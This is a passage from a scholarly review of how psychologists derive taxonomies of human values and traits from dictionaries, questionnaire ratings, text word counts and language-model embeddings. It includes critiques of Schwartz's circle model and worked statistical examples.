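The factors found can depend on whether a list consists of nouns or adjectives. Renner's Conservatism appeared only among the nouns in the larger study. Marriage, homeland and public order are things a person may value rather than personal qualities, so there may be too few adjectives to represent them. But Renner's earlier adjectives had produced a Societal Adjustment factor, so the difference could also come from which adjectives he kept.

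Word choice also affects how clearly a study separates values from traits. The Spanish Competence factor includes "being efficient" and "initiative", which people could easily read as descriptions of themselves, and this may partly explain why it correlated with conscientiousness. Benevolence also correlated with agreeableness, and the Love and happiness factor with extraversion. Renner found low correlations between his value factors and most traits, but people higher in openness to experience tended to score higher on Intellectualism and lower on Conservatism.

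Trait researchers have found the same overlap in their own studies. *The role of word-categories in trait-taxonomy* examines a Dutch trait study that included words other than adjectives. The study found versions of the Big Five and three further factors, Virtue, Competence and Hedonism, whose names could also be names of value factors.

The definition of a value given to judges and respondents also affects the resulting taxonomy. People may find happiness very important without using it to guide decisions, since it is often unclear which choice would make them happier. Judges who look for "what people find important" will therefore admit more feelings and pleasant circumstances than judges who look for guiding principles. The Spanish list included cheerfulness, excitement and being loved, which helped to form Love and happiness. A stricter definition might have left only the words for affection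 towards others, and those could have joined Benevolence.

Names of ideologies and religions are another difficult case. A researcher might remove them because they name belief systems that each contain many values. The Spanish list kept "nationalism", which helped define Idealism along with words like "ecology" and "rebelliousness". Idealism was already the least stable of the seven factors, so removing such words could easily have eliminated it.

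Removing religious words would have narrowed the Benevolence factor in Spain, where they belonged to it. In Austria, religion had its own factor, which would have disappeared if enough of these words were removed. Researchers who want to compare the place of religion in two societies therefore first have to check that both word lists used the same criteria for including religious words.

The Spanish team excluded negative words, which left a list of things that nearly everyone approves of. Respondents can therefore show what they care about less, but not what they reject. Schwartz's survey, by contrast, let respondents mark a value as opposed to their own.

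### Goals

Benjamin Wilkowski and colleagues applied the lexical method to goals in 2020, using English nouns. A goal is an outcome a person is trying to bring about, so it is closer to action than a value is. For example, someone may value wealth without doing anything to become rich.

The PINT taxonomy has four dimensions: Prominence (status, money and power), Inclusiveness (openness to people of all kinds), Negativity Prevention (avoiding bad outcomes) and Tradition (upholding custom, including religion and family). Prominence, Inclusiveness and Tradition are easy to relate to Schwartz's types. Negativity Prevention has no obvious equivalent among the Dutch or Spanish value factors, and researchers who remove negative words from their word list are unlikely to find one.

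### Who supplied the ratings

All 532 Spanish respondents were university students, with an average age of 22. About 80 percent of those whose sex is known were women. Ninety-five percent of the sample studied psychology, teaching or social work, and people who choose those subjects probably agree more than most about the importance of helping others. If so, their ratings of words about helping would vary less, which would weaken the correlations among those words.

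The women rated "Love and happiness" and "Family" higher than the men did, and the men rated "Social recognition" and "Equilibrium" higher. These differences in average ratings do not show that men's and women's values are structured differently, and with only 107 men and 566 words, the study could not have determined whether they are.

The length of the questionnaire probably also affected the answers. In about an hour, the students rated the 566 values, and most also completed a 100-item personality inventory. That leaves between five and six seconds per item, enough for a first reaction to a word but hardly enough to consider whether it guides one's life.

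Renner's first 194 respondents were more varied, with an average age of 32 and a range of occupations, but 144 of them were women. He later tested his questionnaire on a much broader sample of 421 Austrians, which FWF calls close to representative. Salem and Renner (2020), in *Standardization and Validation of a Value Retention Test 2003*, classify it as a quota sample, in which interviewers recruit a set number of people from each group without drawing them at random.

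In this broader sample, younger people scored higher on Materialism and older people on Religiosity, and supporters of different parties differed markedly. Students vary much less in age, so a study of them could miss a dimension that mainly separates the generations. Renner's broader sample could not correct such an omission, because its members rated words that he had already selected and grouped using earlier respondents' answers.

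## 2011 to 2017: the search for a common structure and Schwartz's objections

The Dutch and Austrian taxonomies came from similar procedures but differed in the number and names of their factors. In 2011 De Raad and Renner compared the two directly and arrived at five factors for the two languages together. De Raad, Renner and colleagues then added the Spanish list in *Values in a Cross-Cultural Triangle*, published in 2016. They wanted both to cover the values specific to each country and to find a structure all three shared. Schwartz replied in a comment that these two aims may contradict each other, and that his circular model of values could already accommodate their findings.

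### Three vocabularies in one analysis

The 2016 study reused the ratings from the three national studies, which together covered 1,703 value variables and 1,622 people. Each person had rated words in only one language, so De Raad and colleagues translated all the words into English to find matches. Only 139 were common to all three lists.

They analysed the data jointly in two ways. The first analysis was a PCA of the 139 shared words. It had nearly 12 respondents per word, compared with about one in the national studies, so its loadings are far more precise than any that lexical researchers had previously obtained for values. They compared solutions with two to seven factors across the countries and took a congruence of 0.80 as the minimum for a match, the most lenient of the usual thresholds. The second analysis was a simultaneous component analysis (SCA), which finds one set of components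 that summarises the ratings from several groups. It covered more of the vocabulary than the 139 shared words.

Both analyses produced five components. Schwartz (2017), in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures*, discusses all five from the shared words and four of the five from the SCA. The table pairs the most similar components, though no pair matches exactly.

| PCA of the 139 shared words | SCA of the larger vocabulary |
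|---|---|
| Pleasure: enjoyment, vitality, cheerfulness | Component I: care and support, pleasure in other people's company, trust and understanding, communication |
| Virtue: sincerity, care, respect | Component III: benevolence, awareness, dedication, virtue |
| Self-direction: autonomy, dialogue, individualism | Competence and self-realisation |
| Pride and reputation: wealth, achievement | Status and prestige, including comfort |
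| Spirituality: religion, chastity, tradition | |

The two sets of five do not confirm each other. No SCA component accounted for even 30 percent of the variance in Pleasure or in Virtue, so none correlated with either of them above about 0.55. Care belongs to Virtue in the left column but is grouped with pleasure and trust in the right column. Both analyses used the same people's ratings, so the difference must come from the words and the method. The analysis of shared words suggests that the Dutch, Austrians and Spaniards have a common value of pleasure, but the SCA does not.

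The shared words were also selected because translators could match them twice, which probably favours general terms such as "respect" over terms tied to one country's institutions or habits. Adding languages would leave fewer shared words and make the common structure depend more on which concepts are easy to translate.

### Security and beauty

De Raad and colleagues had argued that a dictionary can reveal where a theorist has given a value too much room, as with security, or too little, as with aesthetics. Schwartz thought the lexical analysis had instead missed security, and that this omission needed explaining. None of their components or facets (the narrower groups of words within a component) had security in its name, which surprised him, and the only word that directly names it came 43rd in the list for competence and self-realisation. Yet people put security before other concerns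 when they feel even moderately threatened, and right-wing politicians appeal to it constantly.

This is a good objection, and the lexical hypothesis strengthens it, since a value that matters so much should have acquired many words. Part of the explanation may be that Schwartz's security is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word. It includes social order and cleanliness, and terms for these could have ended up in other components. In 2012 the Spanish team had found enough words on its own list to represent his Security type. The team's removal of negative words may also have mattered, because people often express a concern for safety by naming what they fear. Restriction of range is another possibility, if nearly everyone in a peaceful country rates safety highly.

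Schwartz was less convincing about aesthetics. He conceded that his survey has only one aesthetic item, "a world of beauty", which he counts under universalism. But he doubted that this was a gap, because researchers in 20 countries had been free to add missing values to the survey and none had added an aesthetic one. However, they had little reason to add one because the survey already included "a world of beauty".

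He also pointed out that "aesthetics" had no component or facet of its own in the 2016 data, where it appeared alongside comfort, consumption and sexuality, and inferred that beauty is not an important motive for many people. If a missing component shows that beauty matters little, it should show the same about security. He was entitled to treat the two cases differently because he had independent evidence from psychology and politics that security is important. But his need for that evidence suggests that a lexical component is neither necessary nor sufficient for a value to be important.

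### Components that load on everything

Schwartz also objected to the use of components instead of factors. He regards a component as a formative index, a score defined by its items, much as the prices of bread, rent and fuel make up a cost-of-living index. The items need not have a common cause, so the score can mix different things. He noted that the facets of each SCA component also loaded to some extent on all four other components. By contrast, he wrote, each of the Big Five has six coherent facets that load almost exclusively on their own factor.

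The comparison with the Big Five is unfair to the lexical method. The six facets per factor come from the NEO questionnaire, for which Costa and McCrae wrote and selected items, whereas De Raad and colleagues had to use words that already existed in the language. Replacing PCA with factor analysis would probably not have helped much, since the two gave nearly identical results for Romanian trait words. The choice between them still limits what a researcher can claim about causes.

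Schwartz's own theory also predicts the overlapping loadings. If values form a continuous circle, then for any set of axes drawn through it, some values will lie close to one axis and others will lie halfway between two and must load on both. If every facet had loaded on only one component, that would have been evidence against the circle.

Schwartz checked whether the five shared-word components measured what their names suggested by comparing how the three countries ranked on each with how they ranked on dimensions from earlier cross-cultural research. Pleasure matched his own dimension of affective autonomy perfectly, and Virtue matched his embeddedness. Self-direction was unrelated to his intellectual autonomy and ran opposite to a well-known measure of individualism. Spirituality ran opposite to a measure of traditional values. These comparisons gave him more confidence in Pleasure and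 Virtue but not in the other three.

Three countries are too few for such a conclusion. They can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated rankings will agree perfectly one time in six. Two of the eight comparisons Schwartz reported agreed perfectly, and chance alone would produce one or two. The Spanish respondents were also all university students, so a difference between "Spain" and "Austria" in these data is partly a difference between students and other people.

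### The words that only one country has

The shared-word analysis used 22 percent of the Dutch list, 28 percent of the Austrian and 25 percent of the Spanish. Schwartz argued that this step removed most of what was unique to each country, and that De Raad and colleagues were therefore imposing one set of categories on everyone, which they had criticised in his work. He did not blame them for it, because in his view anyone who wants to compare cultures has to add an etic step to an emic study.

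The numbers support Schwartz's objection about the 139 words, but the evidence on the SCA, which was supposed to do better, is more mixed. Schwartz counted 15 values specific to the three countries and reported that for five of them no single SCA component accounted for as much as half the variance. The content of those five had been spread over several components, and some of it was lost. It follows that one component did account for at least half the variance in each of the other ten. Whether ten out of 15 is good coverage depends on the content of the other five, because a common component will represent a country's most distinctive value badly. Some of the loss may also be noise, since three of the seven Spanish factors had not replicated between two halves of the Spanish sample, and no common structure can be expected to preserve those.

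Schwartz expected the problem to grow with every language added. He challenged De Raad and colleagues to show that their components could preserve what was specific to each culture and also predict attitudes and behaviour better than existing questionnaires. He doubted that both were possible, because a coherent scale would have to use only the few words that best define a component and leave out the rest of the vocabulary.

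De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017), in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*, replied to each of Schwartz's objections and discussed how well the lexical and theory-driven approaches cover the domain of values. The lexical approach has the better claim to coverage, especially within a single language. A national list of 641 words covers more than Schwartz's 56 items. A common list of 139 words also covers more, but by a much smaller margin, and nobody selected those words for their importance.

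### A circle for any list of words

Schwartz's most ambitious argument was that the lexical lists do not compete with his theory. De Raad and colleagues had called his system a fixed framework that cannot capture what is specific to a culture. He replied that they had confused the theory with his choices about how to divide the circle of values. The theory leaves the number and names of the segments open and predicts only that the values a group recognises will form a circle. If so, value words from a Dutch or Spanish dictionary should also form a circle.

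Schwartz examined how the SCA components divided as De Raad and colleagues extracted more of them. In the seven-component solution, six components resembled his values of power, benevolence, tradition, achievement, self-direction and stimulation. Self-direction, stimulation and achievement had split off from one component of the four-component solution, and benevolence and tradition from one component of the five-component solution. The values within each set are neighbours on his circle, so he took this as a sign that the components were related as his theory implies.

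The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Achievement and stimulation are neighbours only if one skips hedonism, which lies between them but had no counterpart among the six. And if one arranges the six in a circle and randomly picks a set of three and a separate set of two, both sets will consist of neighbours one time in five.

His reading of the facets has a similar weakness. The facets of Component III run from universalism through benevolence to tradition and conformity, a continuous stretch of the circle that fits his theory well. Component I fits only because he interprets its pleasure facet as mainly benevolence, reasoning that the pleasure comes from other people. If he had counted it as hedonism, the component would have joined types from distant parts of the circle. The Spanish Love and happiness factor raised the same difficulty.

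Schwartz knew that the Dutch and Spanish teams had already arranged their values on a plane and obtained circles that differed from his. He suggested that differences in methods and items may contribute, and that a sphere is probably a more accurate model of the values. Points on a sphere form different flat arrangements when viewed from different sides, and their order around the edge may change a little.

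This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the order can vary with the items, the method and the angle of view, a critic needs to know how much variation would count against the theory. The Spanish study put Universalism and Security almost in the same place, which seems more than a small change of order. In 2008, Fontaine and colleagues compared samples of students and teachers from 38 countries and found that the maps deviated more from the common arrangement in less developed countries. Their data came from Schwartz's own survey, so differences in vocabulary cannot fully explain the deviations.

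Borg, Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Personal values and their structure under universal and lexical approaches*, ran a more direct test by reanalysing ratings from the Estonian Value Inventory, the questionnaire that came out of the first lexical study of values. They used multidimensional scaling (MDS), the family of mapping methods that includes Schwartz's SSA, and a related method called unfolding. MDS of correlations maps only the values, while unfolding also places each respondent as close as possible to the values that he or she rated highly. Both the lexical ratings and ratings from an instrument based on Schwartz's theory produced the value circle, and the factors from earlier analyses could be fitted into it.

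This is better evidence for Schwartz than anything he found in the 2016 components, because the Estonian words, which Aavik had helped collect, were not chosen to suit his theory. But it is only one list, and of all the lexical lists it was the most likely to produce his circle, because Aavik and Allik had already found his two broad oppositions in Estonian in 2002. The Dutch and Spanish lists would be harder tests. Still, the result suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the statistics, because a PCA and a map can show different structures in the same ratings.

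### The tendency to rate everything high

One reason for the difference is respondents' general tendency to rate values as important. In the Dutch ratings, the first component accounted for 19.1 percent of the variance and the second for 3.8 percent. In the Spanish ratings, the figures were 17 and 7 percent. Respondents thus differed more in how highly they rated values overall than in any distinction they made between benevolence, competence and status.

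Suppose the general tendency in the earlier four-word example is stronger, so that words from different pairs correlate 0.4 instead of 0.1, while words in the same pair still correlate 0.6. The eigenvalues become 2.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, so the first component accounts for three times as much variance as the second, instead of slightly more.

Rotation spreads the general tendency across the components rather than removing it. After a 45-degree rotation, kindness and helpfulness still load mainly on one component (0.86), but their loading on the other rises from 0.06 to 0.23. A researcher would see every item load at least a little on each component, which was Schwartz's complaint about the SCA.

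To remove the general tendency, many value researchers do only the first half of ipsatizing, which they call centering. They subtract each person's mean and leave the variance as it is. Someone who rates kindness and helpfulness 6 and success and wealth 4 has a mean of 5 and gets centered scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Someone who rates them 4, 4, 2 and 2 gets the same scores.

In the modified example, each word has a variance of 1, and its covariance with the personal mean is (1 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.6. The variance of the mean is also 0.6. Subtracting the mean therefore lowers every variance and covariance by 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6. The variances fall from 1 to 0.4, the covariance within a pair from 0.6 to 0, and the covariance between pairs from 0.4 to −0.2. Dividing by the new variance gives correlations of 0 within a pair and −0.5 between pairs.

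| Ratings | Correlation within a pair | Correlation between pairs | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, raw | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.8, 1.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Original example, centered | 0.27 | −0.64 | 2.55, 0.73, 0.73, 0 |
| Stronger general tendency, raw | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Stronger general tendency, centered | 0 | −0.5 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |

People who prize kindness more also tend to prize success more in the raw ratings, but the two values seem to conflict once the ratings are centered. Part of the apparent conflict between values in centered data comes from subtracting each person's mean rating. This gives each person's scores a fixed total, as in Rokeach's rankings, so the average correlation among n values with equal variances must be −1/(n − 1), even if the raw ratings were unrelated. That average is −0.33 for four values and −0.11 for Schwartz's ten.

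### What centering does to the circle

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, examined the effect in six samples of people who had answered Schwartz's questionnaires. The largest was a representative survey of 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. In its raw data, 44 of the 45 correlations among the ten values were positive, and the other was −0.04. Across the six samples, the first principal component accounted for 27 to 46 percent of the variance. People's scores on it correlated at least 0.978 with their mean ratings, so centering is almost the same as removing this component.

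Centering hardly affected whether the circle appeared, because MDS of this kind uses the order of the correlations. In the four-word example, centering changes their signs but not their order, and kindness stays closer to helpfulness than to success. Centering did change how round the map was. Borg and Bardi measured this with Stress, a number that is 0 when the distances on a map fit the data perfectly. They calculated it for an unrestricted map and for one on which all the values had to lie on a perfect circle.

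| Sample | Free map, raw | Free map, centered | Perfect circle, raw | Perfect circle, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 327 British psychology students | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.155 |
| 69 students in Britain | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.165 | 0.106 |
| 2,261 British residents | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| 151 American adults | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.076 | 0.059 |
| 75 Iranian students | 0.096 | 0.139 | 0.229 | 0.153 |
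| 54,673 Europeans | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.101 | 0.045 |

In every sample, centered ratings fitted a perfect circle better than raw ratings did, but they fitted slightly worse on the unrestricted maps. Borg and Bardi had expected centered ratings to fit better in general, because centering should remove irrelevant variance, and they count their hypotheses as confirmed. Since centering made the data more circular but no easier to map, it may be part of the reason a published figure shows a very neat circle.

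Their unfolding analyses used raw ratings, which retain the general tendency to rate all values high or low. For the 69 students in Britain, a two-dimensional map showed no circle. In three dimensions, the ten values lay almost entirely in one plane, where they formed Schwartz's circle in nearly the predicted order. The respondents were scattered above and below the plane, and those who gave higher ratings overall were closer to it, with a correlation of −0.84 between mean rating and distance. The other samples gave similar results. On this evidence, raw value ratings contain both a circle and a general dimension at right angles to it. A PCA followed by rotation mixes the two, which may be one reason lexical researchers found it hard to see the circle in their components.

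### Are the personal means worth keeping?

Schwartz subtracts the means partly because people use rating scales differently. In a text from 2003 that Borg and Bardi quote, he calls it critical to correct for these differences. He also argues that it is "the tradeoffs between relevant values that influence behavior and attitudes", so a researcher should measure how important a value is to someone relative to that person's other values, even if everyone used the scale in the same way. A person who rates both career and family 7 still has to decide whether to work on Sunday. In 2006 he added that the first unrotated factor reflects scale use or acquiescence, a readiness to agree with any statement, and has no substantive meaning. For MDS, however, he recommends raw scores. The circle on his maps therefore does not depend on the subtraction, although the negative correlations that researchers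 often report between values and other variables may.

For example, Borg and Bardi report that the pooled correlation between agreeableness and valuing power was −0.57 in studies that used centered ratings and −0.25 in studies that used raw ones. No study had reported both, so the two figures come from different people, but they differ in the direction that centering would produce. The raw correlation means that agreeable people care somewhat less about power, while the centered one means that they care less about it compared with everything else they value.

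Borg and Bardi object that a person's mean rating may be informative. Someone who rates every value low may really not be guided much by values, the opposite of what they call value-guidedness. In the European survey, people's mean ratings correlated 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life, 0.21 with optimism and 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. Centering discards this information. For example, it reduced the correlation between valuing self-direction and having a sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11.

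These correlations are small, and acquiescence could account for some of them. Respondents reported their optimism and their feelings about themselves by agreeing or disagreeing with favourable statements, so a person who tends to agree would score high on those items and on the values too. Borg and Bardi cite an earlier study in which people with little formal education produced the Big Five clearly only after a correction for mean ratings. That is hard to explain unless the raw means contained a good deal of response style. The mean rating was only weakly correlated with the specific behaviours in the survey, at 0.09 for meeting friends and 0.07 for attending religious services. Borg and Bardi had expected this because they think value-guidedness matters less for specific behaviour, but the correlations would also be weak if the mean mostly reflected how people fill in questionnaires.

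## 2008 to 2023: value dictionaries for text and structure from embeddings

Ratings depend partly on how people fill in questionnaires, so some researchers have instead looked for values in what people write. In *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations*, Bardi, Calogero and Mullen (2008) gave three reasons for doing this: respondents want to appear admirable and consistent, surveys take a lot of work, and researchers can't survey people who have died.

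Researchers can build a value dictionary, a list of words for a program to count, by choosing words that fit each of Schwartz's ten values. They can also have a program find words that tend to occur together, and treat each group as a possible value. The first method may measure Schwartz's ten values well, but it cannot find others, so only the second can produce a new taxonomy.

### Thirty nouns for ten values

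Bardi and her co-authors chose three nouns for each of Schwartz's value categories, taking candidates from his questionnaire and Roget's Thesaurus. They avoided nouns with several common meanings, such as "practice", which can mean a custom or a doctor's office. They accepted some words only in combination with others. "Respect" need not refer to tradition, but it probably does on a page that also contains "tradition" and "custom".

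To choose among the candidates, they searched American websites with Google and counted the pages containing each word and each pair of words. They then calculated what they called a joint probability:

JP = pages with both words / average number of pages with each word

Suppose 10 million pages contain "kindness", 6 million contain "mercy" and 2 million contain both. The joint probability is 2 million divided by the average of the two words' page counts, 8 million, which gives 0.25. Despite its name, this is not really a probability. It is low whenever one word is much more common than the other. If a word appears on 1 million pages, and all of them also contain a word found on 9 million, the value is only 0.2.

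Bardi and colleagues selected words that often occurred with words for the same value and rarely with words for other values, so the high co-occurrence within each value in the finished lexicon is partly due to the selection. They also applied the 30 nouns to American newspapers from 1900 to 2000, which was a better test. They report that the relations among the values resembled those in questionnaires, and that the values in the newspapers were associated with records of matching behaviour.

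Two unrelated trends that both rise over a century will correlate, so a study of this kind has to rule out this explanation. The values expressed in the newspapers also changed with major political events, but newspapers print more words about security during a war whether or not their readers' values have changed. *Validation of the Serbian Value Lexicon* (2023) later adapted the method to Serbian.

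### The Personal Values Dictionary

Three nouns per value miss most of the ways people refer to values. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) compiled a much longer list for the same ten values in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*. They started with 3,749 words from an earlier thesaurus study, 271 words from Schwartz's questionnaires and the 20,000 most common words in a large collection of web text.

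At least two experts assigned each word to a single value or rejected it, which left 2,570 words. A word that counted towards both benevolence and universalism would have made their scores correlate automatically.

The team then checked whether the words for each value occurred together in real texts. They factor-analysed word counts in half of each of four text collections, and kept a word if it loaded at least 0.1 on a theoretically sensible factor in at least two collections. This standard is lenient, since a loading of 0.1 means a word shares only about 1 percent of its variance with the factor. Even so, it removed 58 percent of the words and left 1,068.

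The table shows the main collections they used to refine and test the dictionary. They later added the platforms of American political parties to these collections. The essays came from Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), who had asked people to write about their values and their activities for *Values in Words*.

| Collection | Texts or authors | Words |
|---|---|---|
| American fiction, 1990–2012 | 19,276 texts | 112.0 million |
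| American fiction, 2016–2017 | 1,422 texts | 5.2 million |
| Personal blogs | 19,320 authors | 64.5 million |
| Political blogs, 2008 | 13,246 posts | 6.9 million |
| Essays on values and activities | 767 authors | 0.16 million |
| Facebook updates | 141,408 authors | 337.1 million |

A person's score for a value is the rate at which they use its words, adjusted for how often they use value words in general. The ten word lists had a high average internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.94), but with about 107 words per value, this requires an average correlation of only 0.13 between words.

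Scores were much less stable over time. For 1,235 bloggers who wrote in both 2003 and 2004, the adjusted scores from the two years correlated 0.32 on average, ranging from 0.16 for power to 0.63 for tradition. The differences seem more likely to come from changes in what the bloggers wrote about than from changes in their values over about eight months.

Maps of the scores showed Schwartz's two broad oppositions in every collection the team mapped. But in three of five collections, self-enhancement was closer to conservation than to openness, the reverse of the usual result in questionnaires.

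Ponizovskiy and colleagues also compared the scores of the essay writers and a subset of the Facebook users with their answers to Schwartz's survey.

| Comparison with the questionnaire | Essays | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Values with a significant correlation | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Size of those correlations | 0.12 to 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| Similarity of a person's whole order of values | 0.41 | 0.33 |
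| The same, after removing what is typical of everyone | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last row matters more than the one above it. Most people rank benevolence high and power low, so a program could predict much of anyone's order of values by guessing the average. In an earlier study that the team cites, descriptions by someone close to the person scored 0.80 and 0.66 on these two measures.

How much people wrote about power, security or conformity did not correlate significantly with their questionnaire scores for those values in either collection. People who wrote more about power or security tended to report valuing self-direction, while those who wrote more about benevolence tended to report valuing conformity. The team speculates that expressing a wish for power in public takes some independence, and that praising kindness is conventional. This is plausible, but they suggested it only after seeing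 the results.

They recommend treating references to values as a separate indicator that complements questionnaires but doesn't measure quite the same thing. In that case, other evidence has to show that the references reflect values. Their dictionary's scores correlated as expected with word counts from other psychological dictionaries, such as a list of words about religion. However, all the counts came from the same texts, and the dictionaries probably share many words.

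Dictionaries that were not designed for values can do about as well. Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe a study of 799 Reddit users in which no category in a general psychological dictionary correlated above 0.18 with a questionnaire score, but the categories together accounted for 14 to 18 percent of the variance. Some of this may be due to chance, since 60 predictors unrelated to the scores would account for 7.5 percent on average in a sample of that size.

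### How word counts mislead

A value dictionary could misread the invented sentence "The power company's latest act of kindness was to cut off our heating." It might list "power" under power and "kindness" under benevolence. The Personal Values Dictionary lists "act" under self-direction, and its developers warn that this could distort the scores of plays. A dictionary with all three entries would count three of the 13 words as references to values. But "power" refers to what the company sells, "kindness" is ironic, and "act" has nothing to do with independence. The writer is probably angry about unfairness or worried about being cold, and the sentence contains no obvious word for either.

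Negation causes a different problem, since "I have no respect for tradition" could count as two references to tradition. Ponizovskiy and colleagues included words with negative meanings because they expect someone who values security to write both "safe" and "dangerous" more often. That makes sense for security, but people also mention tradition to reject it.

The team tested an adjustment for negations and for words such as "very" and "but". It slightly raised the correlations for power, security and conformity, but lowered the average for all ten values from 0.16 to 0.14. Either negation was not the main difficulty, or the adjustment was too crude to correct for it.

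In political language, a word can also express a different value from the one the dictionary assigns it. US Republican platforms from 1960 to 2016 contained more words for self-direction than Democratic ones, although Republican supporters tend to value openness less. The team attributes this to Republicans regarding individual freedom as an American tradition to preserve. "Liberty" can thus express an attachment to the existing order, but the dictionary still counts it as openness.

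The same difficulty arises with text generated by a language model. In *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) repeatedly prompted ChatGPT with the names and definitions of Schwartz's values, along with questionnaire items, and analysed its replies with a theory-based dictionary. A reply to a prompt about security is likely to contain words about security, whatever tendencies the model has. Later researchers used language models to judge whole passages instead of counting words.

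### Themes from six-minute essays

Boyd and his co-authors wanted to avoid imposing categories, so in 2014 they asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives. The participants also wrote about what they had done in the past seven days and completed Schwartz's survey. After the team removed careless responses, 767 people remained.

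The team analysed the essays with the meaning extraction method. A program removes rare words and grammatical words such as "the", and combines different forms of the same word. It then finds words that tend to appear in the same essays. This resembles a lexical study that uses people's words instead of their ratings. The values essays yielded 16 themes, including religion, empathy, work, honesty and indulgence. The researchers decided how many themes to keep mainly by whether they could interpret them.

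Eight of the 16 themes had no correlation as large as 0.1 with any of Schwartz's ten values. Boyd and colleagues concluded that people's own accounts contain values that his questionnaire misses. That may be true of work, which has no category of its own in his theory. But some themes seem to have come from the instructions. The prompt asked about "central" values and "guiding principles", and one theme consisted of words such as "central", "guide" and "principle". Another included "make", "difficult" and "decision", after a prompt that mentioned principles people use to make difficult decisions. Neither theme correlated with the questionnaire, as one would expect if they mostly reflect how closely people followed the prompt's wording.

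The scores also depend on very few words. Boyd and colleagues print one participant's 84-word essay and report a work score of 4.76 percent, compared with an average of 1.10 percent. That score comes from four words, because the essay uses "work" and "hard" once each and "best" twice, and all three are on their list for the work theme. Half of the score has little to do with work, since the participant uses "best" to say that they try their best to stay positive and hope for the best.

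The value themes were better than the questionnaire at predicting what people said they had done. Of 27 themes in the essays about the past week, 14 correlated at least 0.1 with a value theme, while only six did so with one of Schwartz's values. But the comparison favours the value themes. There were 16 of them against ten questionnaire scores, and someone who likes writing about family may do so in both essays, which would raise the correlations between themes but not those with questionnaire scores.

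The team then counted the words from the 16 themes in the updates of 130,828 Facebook users. Among the 1,260 who had also taken Schwartz's survey, only seven themes had a correlation of at least 0.1 with any of his values. When the researchers extracted new themes from the updates, one concerned severe weather and another FarmVille, an online game. The researchers presented these as themes of thought and behaviour, not values, but the themes show how much the result depends on where people are writing.

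Ponizovskiy and colleagues object to all such methods because the structures they produce differ from study to study. Each structure mixes values with the peculiarities of the texts it came from, so it is hard to generalise. The remedy is to check whether the themes recur in other kinds of writing, as lexical researchers check whether factors recur in other samples. A dictionary that starts from Schwartz's categories avoids the problem only because it assumes those categories instead of deriving them from texts.

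### Categories from similarity of meaning

According to Ponizovskiy and colleagues, Christen and colleagues (2016) built categories from the meanings of words. They began with 448 value words from psychological and philosophical texts and added synonyms from online thesauruses, which gave them 3,749 English and 4,775 German words after cleaning. The map they made from these words did not resemble any existing taxonomy.

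Wilson, Shen and Mihalcea published a hierarchical value lexicon in 2018. Ponizovskiy and colleagues report that its starting words came from an online survey, paid online workers and value questionnaires. An algorithm trained on the workers' judgements then sorted the words into a tree with 100 value categories. Researchers can use the tree to count words in narrow categories separately or combine them into broader ones. Shen, Wilson and Mihalcea later presented the lexicon as one way of studying the values of cultural groups through their writing.

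Both studies produced new groupings, but they grouped words by meaning and not by how people's values vary together.

### From embeddings to factors

Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, used a language model to analyse trait adjectives without asking anyone to rate them. They used the 435 familiar adjectives that Saucier and Goldberg (1996) studied, so they could compare their results with 899 sets of human ratings. They first reanalysed those ratings and reproduced the published Big Five, which rules out differences in software as an explanation for their later results.

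Cutler and Condon mainly used DeBERTa, a model Microsoft developed to fill in missing words. They inserted each adjective into the same sentence, which for "kind" reads: "Those close to me say I have a ___ ___ and kind personality." The model represents each blank as 1,024 numbers, from which it can estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to appear there. Cutler and Condon averaged the numbers for the two blanks to get the adjective's embedding.

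The embedding therefore reflects which words would fit beside the adjective. If similar words fit beside "kind" and "generous", their embeddings will be similar. The surrounding sentence also indicates which meaning of the adjective applies. For example, the closest neighbours of "transparent" were "candid", "frank" and "truthful", not words that describe glass.

In the invented example below, four numbers stand in for the 1,024.

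| Position in the embedding | Kind | Generous | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The columns for "kind" and "generous" correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at −0.3 with "strict". Cutler and Condon calculated all 94,395 correlations among the 435 adjectives and then used PCA. The calculation is the same as in a lexical study, but the rows are positions in an embedding instead of people.

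The first three unrotated components had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 with those from the human ratings. They corresponded roughly to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Cutler and Condon took 0.85 as the lower limit of fair similarity, and only the first component reached it. When they combined eight sentences, including one about in-laws and one about an arch-enemy, the congruences rose to 0.93, 0.83 and 0.81, but the second and third were still slightly below the limit. Emotional stability and intellect did not emerge as clear, separate components.

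Cutler and Condon acknowledge that they tried numerous models and sentences before settling on their main analysis, so they tested how much these choices mattered. Seven of the eight sentences gave the same first three components as the combined analysis. The choice of adjectives also had little effect on those three components, even with 17,913 terms from Allport and Odbert's list.

The choice of model mattered more. Of the 18 they tried, the larger general-purpose models came closest to the human ratings. A model trained to recognise toxic comments yielded only one dimension, and one trained on health records performed poorly. All 18 are now several generations old, so newer models might recover the two missing factors.

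They also entered English and Spanish adjectives together into a multilingual model. The first component separated the English words from the Spanish ones, and the familiar dimensions appeared in later components. Embeddings may make it easier to compare languages, but researchers would first have to remove such differences.

### Predicting how ratings correlate

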